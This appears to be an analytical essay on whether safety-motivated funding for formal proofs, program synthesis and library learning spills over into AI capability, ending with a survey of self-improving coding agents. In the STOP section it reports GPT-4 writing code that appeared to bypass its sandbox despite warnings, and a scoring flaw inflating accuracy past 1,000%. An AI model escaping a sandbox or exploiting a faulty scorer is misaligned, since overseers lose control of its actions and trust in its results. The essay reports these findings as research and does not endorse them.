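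Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, an open platform from a group at Columbia University. The platform maps how theorems depend on one another, and it made the agents more capable without any further training. Anthropic also reports that writing Lean seems to help Claude find new results, because Claude can check its guesses along the way. Funders of the tools bet should therefore expect some spillover even if no developer trains on what they release.

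Even larger amounts of checked proof may follow. On 6 December 2026, Bhatt and Kollár released about 4.5 million lines of Lean from an anonymous sender (*Resolutions*, 2026). The code proves that mathematicians can smooth out the sharp points of geometric shapes in number systems where the classic proof does not apply. Bhatt and Kollár do not say whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

### Does the skill spread beyond proofs?

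The results so far concern mathematics and verified code. Ren and colleagues tested their prover only on mathematics, and Poesia and colleagues tested theirs only on verification. The skill did transfer within mathematics, where DeepSeek's prover trained mostly on school-level problems but proved 37.1% of a set of university-level ones. But school-level and university-level mathematics are much closer to each other than proving theorems is to, say, designing a better way to train neural networks.

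The closest measurements of wider transfer use logic problems written in ordinary language. *VeriLogic* (2026) trained three models with feedback from Lean on their chains of reasoning, and accuracy rose on all six benchmarks. This is evidence of transfer from formal to informal reasoning, but the problems were exercises in strict logic. The method also rewarded the response as a whole and let models repair failed proofs, so Lean's verdict may account for only part of the gain.

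In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), however, a version of a model that had to write a complete Lean proof after reasoning in ordinary language ended up less accurate, and reasoned less soundly, than one rewarded for its final answers. The proof-writing version earned its reward 13.77% of the time on one set of logic problems and 4.35% on a harder set. The few proofs that Lean accepted were often a single automatic command with little connection to the model's reasoning.

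The formula for A suggests why. If each attempt has an independent 4.35% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail about 70% of the time, and the model learns nothing from that group. A stronger model would succeed more often and learn more from the same checker. So this failure is evidence about one weak starting model, and it gives little reassurance about models that can already write long proofs.

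Some researchers in secure program synthesis doubt that skill at proving theorems transfers well even from mathematics to software. Mathematical theorems are usually short but may need a brilliant idea to prove, whereas a theorem about software has to describe a whole codebase and the steps of its proof are mostly routine. But the work on Fermat's Last Theorem required 29,500 intermediate theorems, which is much closer to managing a large codebase, and a general-purpose model also wrote the zlib proofs. The distinction may matter less as models get better at keeping track of very large projects.

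To measure the spillover, a funder needs a different experiment. Two copies of one model would get the same amount of training, one on machine-checked proofs and the other on ordinary problems with known answers. Both would then attempt tasks that contain no proofs, such as planning experiments or improving the training of another model. If the copy trained on proofs did no better, the case for funding proof data would be much stronger. Comparing it only with a copy given no extra training would exaggerate the spillover, because a developer without proofs will train on something else.

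### "Win-win" or free training material?

ARIA's programme director, David Dalrymple, welcomes the use of his tools by frontier AI companies. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that AI had improved so fast that many of the abilities his programme meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. ARIA therefore dropped its plan for specialised AI systems and focused on an open-source toolkit for stating and proving facts about software, hardware and groups of AI agents. One possible first product is a firewall that comes with a proof, to protect the internet connections of power grids and air traffic control.

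Dalrymple expects AI companies to train on the toolkit, because they are always looking for hard new tasks. He also expects a small, trusted checker to be much harder to cheat than test cases. He calls this a "win-win" because ARIA's tools become more valuable if the next models are better at proving things with them.

A critic would call this free training material, because public money pays for a stock of difficult problems that the companies can use, along with a reliable way to mark the answers. Christian Szegedy is a pioneer of machine translation into formal mathematics. TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* summarises his view that such translation offers a robust path to AI safety and also supplies the data for training models that could surpass human scientists.

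Much of this dispute depends on whether the companies would soon have equivalent material without ARIA's release. If they would, the release speeds them up very little. DeepMind was producing its own formal problems by the million in 2024, and Formal Disco shows that a university group can generate verified programs in bulk. But Dalrymple himself says the toolkit "could be invaluable" to the companies. If he is right, it is harder to argue that the release makes no difference to their progress.

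The two wins also arrive at different times. An AI company can start training on a toolkit the week it appears, while the operator of a power grid may take years to replace its firewall. During those years, the toolkit mostly benefits capability. The "win-win" is therefore more convincing when the toolkit contains finished protection that people can install quickly than when it contains mainly hard problems. Even so, critics should accept that companies will train their models on something, and that a reward that is hard to cheat may teach a model less about cheating.

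### Proofs that pay for themselves

Verified code protects people only if programmers use it. Some advocates of secure program synthesis argued in 2026 that most programmers won't use it unless proofs also make them more productive. They gave the example of a manager at a four-person start-up who has no interest in paying to prevent a security fault that might appear a year from now. The advocates want tools that use specifications to help coding agents work faster. A precise specification can serve as a plan for an agent, as documentation that can't go out of date without anyone noticing, and as a quick way to check whether the work is right.

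If they are right, funders cannot get a verified-code tool widely adopted without also making AI coding agents more capable.

The tie is looser than that, because a firm can have other reasons to adopt. Roughly, it will use proofs if

s + t > c

where s is the expected saving from faults that never happen, t is the value of the programmers' time saved, and c is the cost of the proofs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has a 10% chance of a fault costing $20,000, so that s is $2,000. If the proofs cost $5,000, they must also save $3,000 of programmers' time. If they cost $1,500, the firm will adopt them even if they save no time at all.

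Cheaper proofs therefore weaken the link between adoption and productivity. Large losses from faulty software also weaken it, which is why banks and hospitals may adopt first, and laws that made firms liable for such software would have the same effect. Barrett told Latent Space that Amazon's production systems already call cvc5, an automated-reasoning solver he helped create, billions of times a day. But proofs are getting cheaper mainly because general-purpose models are getting stronger. A funder can count on this trend without paying for it, but the cheaper proofs will come with stronger general capabilities.

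### Stronger models make safety mathematics cheaper

Capability gains can also help safety research. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes work by Resolution, an AI safety start-up that studies how neural networks learn. Its researchers wanted to use a deep theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in the 1960s, also about smoothing out the sharp points of geometric shapes. The theorem is relevant because a network's possible settings form a kind of landscape, in which height measures how badly the network performs, and the shape of the low ground seems to affect how well the network handles new cases.

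One researcher worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan, then left a coordinating agent to carry it out. This took about a week and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean for an estimated $135,000, or about 23 cents a line. Resolution has since used the result to extend parts of its theory of learning. Such a project used to take experts years, so a small company could hardly have considered it.

The example supports Dalrymple's decision to stop funding specialised AI and wait for general AI. It gives weaker support to the claim that capability gains improve safety enough to justify them. So far Resolution has cheaper mathematics and a better theory, but it has not yet shown that these make any AI system safer. It aims to shape how models learn, which would interest any company that trains them. It also expects this kind of mathematics to lead to a rigorous science of automated research, which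 developers could use to build more powerful AI. Those developers can buy the same models at the same price and have far more money to spend.

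## Would better program search and library learning make AI in general more capable?

The amount of spillover from the library bet would depend on how well program search and library learning work, both on their own and as parts of neural systems.

### How DreamCoder builds its own language

DreamCoder cycles through three phases. In the waking phase, it uses a neural network to guide its search for programs that solve a set of tasks. In the abstraction phase, it adds the most useful shared pieces of its solutions to its library. In the dreaming phase, it trains the network to guide the next search.

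Half of the network's training comes from real tasks and half from imagined ones. The system imagines a task by joining pieces of its library at random to make a program and running the program to see what it does. It then tries to solve the resulting task. Ellis and colleagues needed imagined tasks because they usually had only 100 to 200 real ones, too few to train a network.

The abstraction phase looks for the library L that minimises

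cost(L) + Σ cost(p | L)

where cost(L) is roughly the length of the library, cost(p | L) is roughly the length of a solution p written with that library, and the sum covers all the solved tasks. In the earlier list-processing example, storing "sort, reverse, keep the first three" takes three operations. Each use then replaces three operations with one, which saves two. If only one program uses the piece, the total grows by one operation. If two programs use it, the total shrinks by one. So a piece is worth storing only if the system reuses it.

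Programs can share pieces that are hard to see. For example, one program doubles every number in a list, and another subtracts one from every number. Both do something to each item in turn, but when they are written in basic operations, neither contains "do this to every item" as a separate piece. DreamCoder therefore rewrites its solutions in many equivalent ways until the common piece appears. These two short programs have about 10^14 possible rewritings, but DreamCoder stores them compactly enough to process them in minutes.

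With ten minutes for each problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards. It also learned to sort a list with five calls to its library. The same program takes 32 calls when written in the original operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it. In another test, DreamCoder started with arithmetic and basic list operations and worked out 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples.

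When Ellis and colleagues removed either the network or the library learning, the system solved fewer new tasks. The same algorithm worked in eight domains, including planning block towers and drawing, so the method is general even though each library is specialised.

These results are now outdated. DreamCoder took about five days on 64 processors to learn to solve 20 introductory programming exercises, and language models now write far longer programs.

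### What Stitch made faster

DreamCoder's abstraction phase could not handle large collections of long programs because the number of possible rewritings grows too quickly. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson et al., 2022) replaced that phase with a tool called Stitch. Stitch starts with an outline of a possible reusable piece of code, with gaps left in it, and counts the places where the outline fits the existing programs.

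Filling a gap in an outline can never increase the number of places it fits. Suppose an outline fits four places, each six symbols long. However Stitch completes it, the resulting piece can save at most 4 × 6 = 24 symbols. If Stitch has already found a piece that saves 30, it can discard the outline and every piece that could be made from it.

Stitch ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, used about a hundredth of the memory, and usually found libraries at least as good. Bowers and colleagues also tested eight collections of 250 programs, for tasks such as drawing machine parts or building towers. DreamCoder found no shared piece in any of them, even with hours of computing and 256 gigabytes of memory. Stitch took between a quarter of a second and 77 seconds, and its libraries made programs that it had not been given 2.55 to 11.57 times shorter.

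But Stitch only compresses programs that somebody has already found. If compression takes a fifth of a system's running time, making it instantaneous makes the whole system only 1.25 times as fast. The larger effect on capability would come from applying library learning to big collections of existing code, which DreamCoder could not handle. Even then, a system benefits only if it uses the library when it writes something new.

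### Libraries that go unused

Several library learners built on language models have been found to reuse very little of what they save. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined two with reported gains in mathematics. LEGO-Prover writes proofs for Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, and saves lemmas for later problems. It learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but its model was given only 1,233 of them in the final, successful attempts. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. The other system, TroVE, saves Python functions as it answers questions. Across 3,201 questions, it reused a saved function in a correct answer three times.

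Berlot-Attwell and colleagues switched off the sharing between problems to find out where the better scores came from. LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer problem, although the test had just 12 problems. TroVE's accuracy on number theory rose from 25.8% to 29.0% without its library. The original gains more likely came from LEGO-Prover correcting its own failed attempts and TroVE taking a majority vote among 15 answers.

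A follow-up paper, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), also measured the computation used to keep a library. With GPT-4o and 50 attempts at each problem, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of a sample, and a simpler method without a library solved 23.1%. But each of LEGO-Prover's attempts used about six times as much computation. With equal computation, the scores were 23.8% and 23.1%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the library reduced performance, with LEGO-Prover scoring 17.5% and the simpler method 35.9%.

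These experiments used old models and sets of mathematics questions that may offer little to reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that the questions in TroVE's set are very varied, and that standard Python libraries already contain most of what the questions have in common. A library might be much more useful for a company's software, which performs similar operations thousands of times.

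Since then, developers have moved on to "skills", saved instructions or code that a language-model agent can load for a particular kind of task. The evidence is still mixed. *SkillComposer* (2026) cites benchmark studies in which skills selected by people helped agents substantially, while skills that agents wrote for themselves brought no gain on average. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, still describe reuse across different domains as difficult. They track how useful each skill has been and remove those that do not help, which they report improves results. *Skill-Pro* (2026) is the clearest counterexample to the earlier findings, though in a narrow setting. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, agents used the same learned skills in similar proportions as the game got harder, and different language models could use those skills.

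A library that nobody reuses has little capability spillover, but it also has little value for safety. If a person spends an hour checking a piece of the library that 50 programs use, that comes to a little over a minute per program, compared with the full hour if only one program uses it. Reuse also saves computation, so the safety benefit and the capability gain increase or decrease together.

### AlexNot and its neural partner

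AlexNot shows how far program search can go today without a neural network. Its creators, Case and Danger, tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in a series begun by Ndea co-founder François Chollet. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help much.

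Case and Danger built AlexNot around an evolutionary search, which changes and recombines candidate programs and keeps the best. It favours programs that are short and make few errors on the examples. Handmade pattern-matchers guide the search, using concepts such as movement, counting, and whether things are the same or different. People can read every step, and the system keeps a range of plausible programs instead of a single answer.

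AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 puzzles in the public test set (13.33%), at a tiny cost per puzzle. For comparison, Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports 7% on ARC-AGI-2 for a small neural network trained from scratch. Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system from NVIDIA researchers that won the 2025 contest, and the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

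To measure the gain, we need NVARC's own score on the same puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three test sets of 120 puzzles: a public one, a semi-private one for the live leaderboard, and a private one for the final ranking. NVIDIA reports that NVARC scored 27.64% on the live leaderboard. Its better-known score of 24.03%, from the organisers' technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), is for the private set. Comparing the pair with the private score would make the gain look almost twice as large as it was.

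| System | Year | Puzzle set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 2026 | Public | 13.33% |
| NVARC | 2025 | Semi-private | 27.64% |
| NVARC with AlexNot | 2026 | Semi-private | 31.53% |
| NVARC | 2025 | Private | 24.03% |
| Fields Model | 2026 | Private | 91.25% |

On the matching set, adding AlexNot to NVARC raised the score by about 3.9 percentage points, or roughly five puzzles out of 120, assuming NVARC ran as it had in the contest. If AlexNot also solves about 13% of the semi-private puzzles, NVARC could already solve around seven in ten of the puzzles AlexNot solves. The gain is modest, but it came from a system that scored less than half as much as NVARC.

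Both systems are now far behind. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set in the results released on 4 December 2026, and that Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model won with 91.25%. The leading general-purpose models are now tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games with no stated rules or goals. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with an adapter for its provider's models.

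Case and Danger, who built one of the best recent examples of an alternative to neural AI, conclude that "neural + symbolic is better than either alone" and sketch ways for language models to turn themselves into hybrids. Their conclusion is a warning for any safety funder hoping to replace neural AI.

### Taking the search and leaving the readability

Developers of neural networks began using program search some time ago. In 2020, every winning entry in the first ARC-AGI contest used it. By 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had the language model GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and tested them on the examples, scoring 43% on the original, easier puzzles. Knoop and Chollet (2024) describe this result in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* and argue that general AI would need to combine the two.

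Greenblatt found that the score rose by about the same amount each time the number of programs doubled. In simplified form,

score = a + b log₂ k

where k is the number of programs tried, a is the score with one program, and b is the gain from each doubling. A better search that needs only one program where the old one needed g adds b log₂ g points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 3 points and the new search needs an eighth as many programs. The score rises by 9 points, as much as from eight times the computing power. The relationship must flatten out before 100%, but until then any developer who adopts the method gets the gain, whatever the original funder intended.

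Developers also don't have to keep the programs. Jeremy Berman took first place on the original ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024 with an evolutionary search over Python programs. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes how he later kept the search but replaced the Python with plain English instructions. The new version scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best was 25%. The underlying models had also improved, so the change of language may explain only part of the gain. People can read English instructions even more easily than code, but a neural network has to interpret them, so nobody can prove what it will do when it follows them.

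Other developers have improved results by changing the system around a model. The company Poetiq scored 54% on the semi-private set in late 2025, compared with 45% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, and TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq's system cost less than half as much per puzzle. But extra structure does not always help a strong model. In an interim round of the 2026 contest, ARC Prize recognised an entry built on an open language model, and the entry's best run had all of its extra components switched off.

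The most advanced models now produce some of the symbols themselves. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra wrote compact notes that recorded the state of each game and what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed this as vindicating his long campaign for symbolic world models, but complained that outsiders knew little about how the system worked and could not tell how robust the ability was. A person may be able to read the notes without knowing why the network wrote them or whether it will act on them.

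Developers can use program search without producing readable code, though the two sometimes go together. Greenblatt kept his candidates as programs because a computer could run them on the examples and reject the bad ones. Developers keep the parts of program synthesis that improve results, which sometimes include readable code, but they have much less reason to make the system that writes the code readable too.

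### Why safety value and spillover rise together

Program-based AI that could replace neural networks would itself be a large advance in capability. The safety gain and the spillover could therefore both be large if program search becomes strong, but both are small if it stays weak.

We can write the net effect as

N = rD − hB

where D is the amount of neural AI that program-based AI displaces, r is the reduction in risk from each unit displaced, B is the improvement in neural AI from borrowing the method, and h is the harm from each unit of improvement. The dilemma is that better program search raises both D and B.

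The problem is worse because B can rise much earlier than D. D may stay near zero for years, since developers are unlikely to switch to less capable systems. B can rise sooner because a method that is too weak to compete can still fill gaps in a neural system. AlexNot could not have replaced NVARC, but it improved NVARC's results. A funder who pays for steady progress towards competitive program-based AI should therefore expect the spillover to come first.

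However, the early spillover may be small. NVARC failed on most of its puzzles, which left plenty for a weak partner to solve. But a system that already scores 91.25% can gain at most 8.75 points, and a weak partner may fail on the same hard puzzles. Leading developers also have their own search methods, so another AlexNot would probably change very little for them.

That eases the concern about spillover somewhat, but it also weakens the case for betting on library learning. The winning score on the private set rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, so a replacement for the leading developers' models now has to score almost four times as high on this test as it would have in 2025. It is hard to believe both that program search is too far behind to help those developers and that it may soon replace their models.

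### Keeping the gains in a narrow domain

One way to avoid capability spillover is to fund program synthesis that works very well in a single domain. For example, a program-based controller for an insulin pump could replace a neural controller without helping anyone build a general AI system, and companies that make language models could reuse little of it.

If a Microsoft Excel user turns "Alan Turing" into "A.T.", Excel's text-editing tool can work out a program that turns "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." Such tools rely on building blocks and search strategies that experts designed by hand for editing text. This takes a lot of work, but it also limits the gains to text editing, because text-editing operations are of little use for planning a robot's movements.

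DreamCoder was designed to remove that handwork. Its finished libraries were narrow, but the method for learning them transferred easily to new domains. Case and Danger likewise made a version of AlexNot that finds equations in scientific and business data. A funder who wants to keep the gains narrow should therefore pay for the library or the finished controller rather than a better way to learn libraries.

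Restricting the work to narrow domains is enough for some products, but it gives up most of the library bet's ambition. Safety funders worry most about general AI systems, and a safer insulin pump does not replace those. A tool with a single use could also still speed up AI, and a program-search tool made solely to improve machine-learning code would be the most likely to do so.

### Adding assurance without performance

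A funder could also support methods that make programs easier to check but no easier to find. Suppose a neural model has written 250 programs for a hospital. Stitch could find the pieces that several programs share, even if the model made no attempt to reuse code. People could then name each piece, test it and write down what it must do. This would make the existing programs easier to check without finding new ones or solving new tasks.

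This way of avoiding spillover is stronger than the previous one, because there is little search that developers of neural models could adopt. The findings on LEGO-Prover and TroVE also support it. If language models tend not to use libraries, a library can help human readers without making the models much more capable.

But careful checking may also produce the kind of library that models can use. *SkillComposer* cites studies in which skills selected by people helped agents substantially. A hospital's library of well-named, tested pieces of code is a selected set of skills, and a coding agent could load it before writing the next program. The gain would be mostly in hospital software, so the spillover should be smaller than from a new search algorithm. The spillover would grow if the funder released tools for building such libraries automatically from any company's code.

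Developers may also decline to use a method that improves assurance but not performance. Neural AI would still do the work, with better checks on its output. That has value, but a funder should count it as better checking of neural AI, not as progress towards replacing it.

### Designs that lose their advantage in a merger

Perhaps researchers could build program-based AI that is strong on its own but has no parts that would improve neural systems. For example, its search might depend on running millions of small, exact steps each second, and adding a neural network anywhere would slow it down too much.

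The experiments so far point the other way. DreamCoder solved more tasks with a neural guide at every depth of library that Ellis and colleagues examined, and AlexNot improved NVARC without any need to mix their internal parts. There is also a general reason to doubt that such a design could exist. A neural developer can leave the program-based system intact and call it as a tool. If choosing between the two systems is cheap and reliable, then

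H ≥ max(n, p)

where H is the performance of the combination, n that of the neural system alone, and p that of the program-based system alone. The combination can always use whichever part does better on the task at hand. In practice, it may sometimes choose the wrong answer or run out of time, so it can fall short. But a program-based system that clearly beats neural AI at some task is exactly the kind of tool that a neural developer would want to call.

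This makes it harder for program-based AI to replace neural AI than the dilemma suggests. Program-based AI has to be preferable to neural AI that can use program-based AI, and better performance alone will rarely make it so.

Merging the two approaches does remove the assurance that a purely program-based system offers. If a regulator required people to be able to inspect every rule behind a medical decision, a program-based system could qualify, but not a combination that sometimes relied on a neural network's judgement. A neural network could still help to find the program, provided that the hospital ran only the finished code. The purely program-based system would then win in that market even if the combination were slightly more accurate. Developers in other markets could still use the combination, and they would also get the stronger search.

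## Could this research bring self-improving systems sooner, or on less hardware?

The developer of a program that writes programs can give it its own source code as the next task. If the program can rewrite its own search procedure, which the toy list-processor cannot do, the improved procedure may then find an even better one.

Code suits this kind of self-modification much better than a neural network does. Making a useful change to a network requires further training on expensive hardware, while changing a line of code takes almost no computing power. A computer can immediately run the new version, compare its score with the old version's, and undo the change if the score is worse.

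Most AI agents now combine a language model, which writes the text and code, with a scaffold, which is ordinary code that prompts the model, controls which tools it can use and selects from its answers. Most self-improving systems so far rewrite the scaffold and leave the model unchanged.

### From proofs to trial and error

The earliest design in this line resembles the proof bet. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms describing its hardware, its software, what it knows of its environment, and its goal, which is a quantity to maximise. A proof searcher goes through pairs of proofs and programs until it finds a proof that running the paired program will serve the goal better. According to Schmidhuber's later essay *2006* (2007), the machine could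 destroy its own proof searcher if it proved that this would help.

Nobody has made the design practical, because such proofs are almost never available. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. A tool built for one set-up may confuse the agent in another, so even this seemingly obvious improvement can't be proved from axioms in advance.

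It is relatively easy to prove that rewritten code gives the same outputs as the original. That proof, plus a test showing that the new code is faster, is enough to justify the replacement. Verified-code research could therefore help a self-improving system speed up its code, but it would help much less with changes whose value depends on how a language model responds.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, replaced the proof with a measurement. Their system starts with a short program called an improver. It takes a scoring function u, a program s and a language model L, asks the model for several better versions of s, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver then receives its own code as the program to improve:

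Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, and û is the average score that an improver achieves on a set of practice problems.

In the practice problem, a program must predict the labels of new ten-bit strings from labeled examples, some of which are mislabeled. The correct label depends on whether a hidden selection of the string's bits contains an odd or even number of ones. With GPT-4, average performance rose over the first three rounds. One of the resulting improvers also did better than the original on five other problems without further changes. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, it scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original, but on an assignment problem it scored only 22.1%, compared with 20.6%.

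The same loop failed with weaker models. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs gained at least three percent. Average performance fell over successive rounds with both GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model. The weaker models often generated sensible ideas but faulty code, and a faulty improver does worse in the next round.

Work on STOP also revealed two problems that matter for safety. In an early version, an improved program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring function calculated its accuracy as over 1,000%. Zelikman and colleagues told the model to keep generated code inside a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do little damage. In 10,000 attempts to improve the improver, GPT-4 wrote code that appeared to bypass the sandbox 0.42% of the time, and an explicit warning did not lower the rate.

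### Two loops from 2025 and their successors

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on whatever code a person gives it. The user marks the blocks that may change and supplies a function that scores the result (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The system keeps a database of scored programs, prompts a language model with some of them to get edits, and runs the edited program. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

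Google also applied AlphaEvolve to its own AI development. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made one kernel, a small, heavily used piece of code, 23% faster. This cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on, by 1%. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), by May 2026 the company regularly used it to help design its next AI chips. It had also taken two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a job that had previously taken people months.

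This loop already speeds up the training of the model that drives it, but the gain from each round is small. The two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that.

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites a complete coding agent. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. A human-written procedure turns that agent's logs into a proposal for one new feature, which the agent then adds to a copy of its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than the agent it was copied from.

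The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

w = s / (1 + n), with s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

where α is the share of test tasks it solves and n is the number of working versions already made from it. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine such descendants gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves only a fifth of them but has no descendants gets 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to try it. This persistence paid off, since the path to the best agent passed through two versions that scored lower than their parents.

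Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python software, rose from 20% to 50%. The first agent could only view and overwrite whole files. Later versions could view selected lines and replace an exact piece of text. They could also make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

The July 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* traces several successors to this system, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the success of its whole line of descendants. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the procedure that proposes changes editable too. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes another self-improving coding agent that runs on an open model.

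Other successors don't use scores during the search. In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) give an agent only the records of its earlier attempts to modify itself. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that drafts several improvements to the same agent and checks only that each version runs and stays within permitted limits.

| System | What changes | What scores the change | Measured gain | What stays fixed |
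|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Any of its own software | A proof that the change serves the goal | None | No part of the software |
| STOP | The improver program | Results on practice problems | 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT | The language model |
| AlphaEvolve | Code that the user marks | A function the user supplies | 1% less training time for Gemini | The user's scoring function |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Coding tests | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified | The model, the archive rules and the proposal procedure |
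| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the proposal procedure | Tests in several fields | 0% to 71% at predicting which papers a conference accepted | The model, the tests and the rule for picking agents |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Coding tests | 50.8% to 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks | The model |
| SelfSearch | The agent's code | Nothing during the search | 1.2 and 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, with two families of models | The model and the code that runs it |

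The gain reported in Hyperagents is less impressive than it looks. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right one.

### How much comes from the search?

Researchers can separate the contributions with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system and measure the loss. The full Darwin Gödel Machine rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. When Zhang and colleagues made the original agent do all the modifying, the system reached 39%, so self-modification accounted for 11 of the 30 points gained. When they removed the archive, it reached only 23%, losing nearly all the gain. The archive is the kind of search method that program-synthesis researchers study, so better search mattered here.

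In a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, newer models raised scores far more than self-modification did. The study started from an agent closely based on the Darwin Gödel Machine's first one, which had scored 20% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025. Before any self-modification, the new version scored 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 81.7% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The two studies used different selections of tasks, and Yang and colleagues had added a library of instructions, but newer models must account for most of the increase of 55 to 62 points. Ten generations of self-modification then added one to five points on average.

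In the paper's own ablation, self-reference had a small effect. When the first agent did all the editing, the average score was 1.7 points lower with the GPT models and 2.9 points lower with the DeepSeek models, a difference of between two and four tasks out of 120. Gains were larger on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where one agent rose from 43.8% to 55.1%, but the other agent from the same search rose by only 1.1 points.

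*Mendel Gödel Machine* is the main evidence on the other side. Every version used the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the rise of 42.4 points came from the code around it. The final score was 79.7% without a component that steers the search towards promising agents, and 74.6% without one that appears to carry useful information from round to round. The AI company Imbue (2026) likewise reports that evolving code multiplied the open model Kimi K2.5's score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by 2.8, but the same method scored 95% with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

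These results are compatible if search mainly fixes poor scaffolds that keep a model from using its full ability. An agent that can only overwrite whole files has a lot of room for improvement. A strong model in a decent scaffold has less, though it has more on harder tasks. The improvements also transfer unevenly between models. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved for SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19% to 59.5%, whereas the one it evolved for Polyglot raised the same model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

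### Why the loops level off

Self-improvement can continue for a long time without running away. Let a be the first gain and g the size of each gain relative to the one before. If g stays constant and below 1, the total gain is

a + ag + ag² + … = a / (1 − g)

If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before it (g = 0.5), the total never exceeds 20 points. Progress accelerates only if g is above 1, meaning each improvement leads to a larger one.

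None of these systems has shown that. *Parthenon Law* (2026), a study of agents for legal work, found that gains came in jumps followed by plateaus. Agents built on two unrelated models ended within 0.4 percentage points of each other. A jump came when the loop added something basic that the scaffold had lacked, and the number of such additions is limited.

*Hyperagents*, a paper by Zhang and colleagues, gives the best evidence that a system can get better at making improvements. They took an improver that had evolved on predicting paper acceptances and designing rewards for a simulated robot, and applied it to grading mathematics solutions. Within 50 rounds it produced an agent that scored 0.63, while the original improver made no progress. Transferring the improver alone gave almost all of the benefit. The evolved improver used ordinary methods it had developed itself, keeping a record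 of scores and notes on what had gone wrong.

But when Zhang and colleagues let both kinds of system run for 200 rounds and keep changing their improvers, the one with the head start reached 0.64 and the one without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier learning saved time without clearly leading to a higher score, and they acknowledge that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

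The ceiling has several causes. The language model stays frozen, so the scaffold can only make better use of the model's existing abilities. A benchmark can't measure much further progress once scores approach 100%. A loop that relies on automatic scoring is limited to tasks a computer can evaluate, which is why AlphaEvolve's developers left out tasks that need manual experiments. To remove these limits, a system would have to do AI research itself, by training better models and reliably judging its own results.

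### What frontier models already do

General-purpose models have advanced quickly in that direction. METR, which tests AI systems on long tasks, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. They were about an hour in March 2025. On newer and harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

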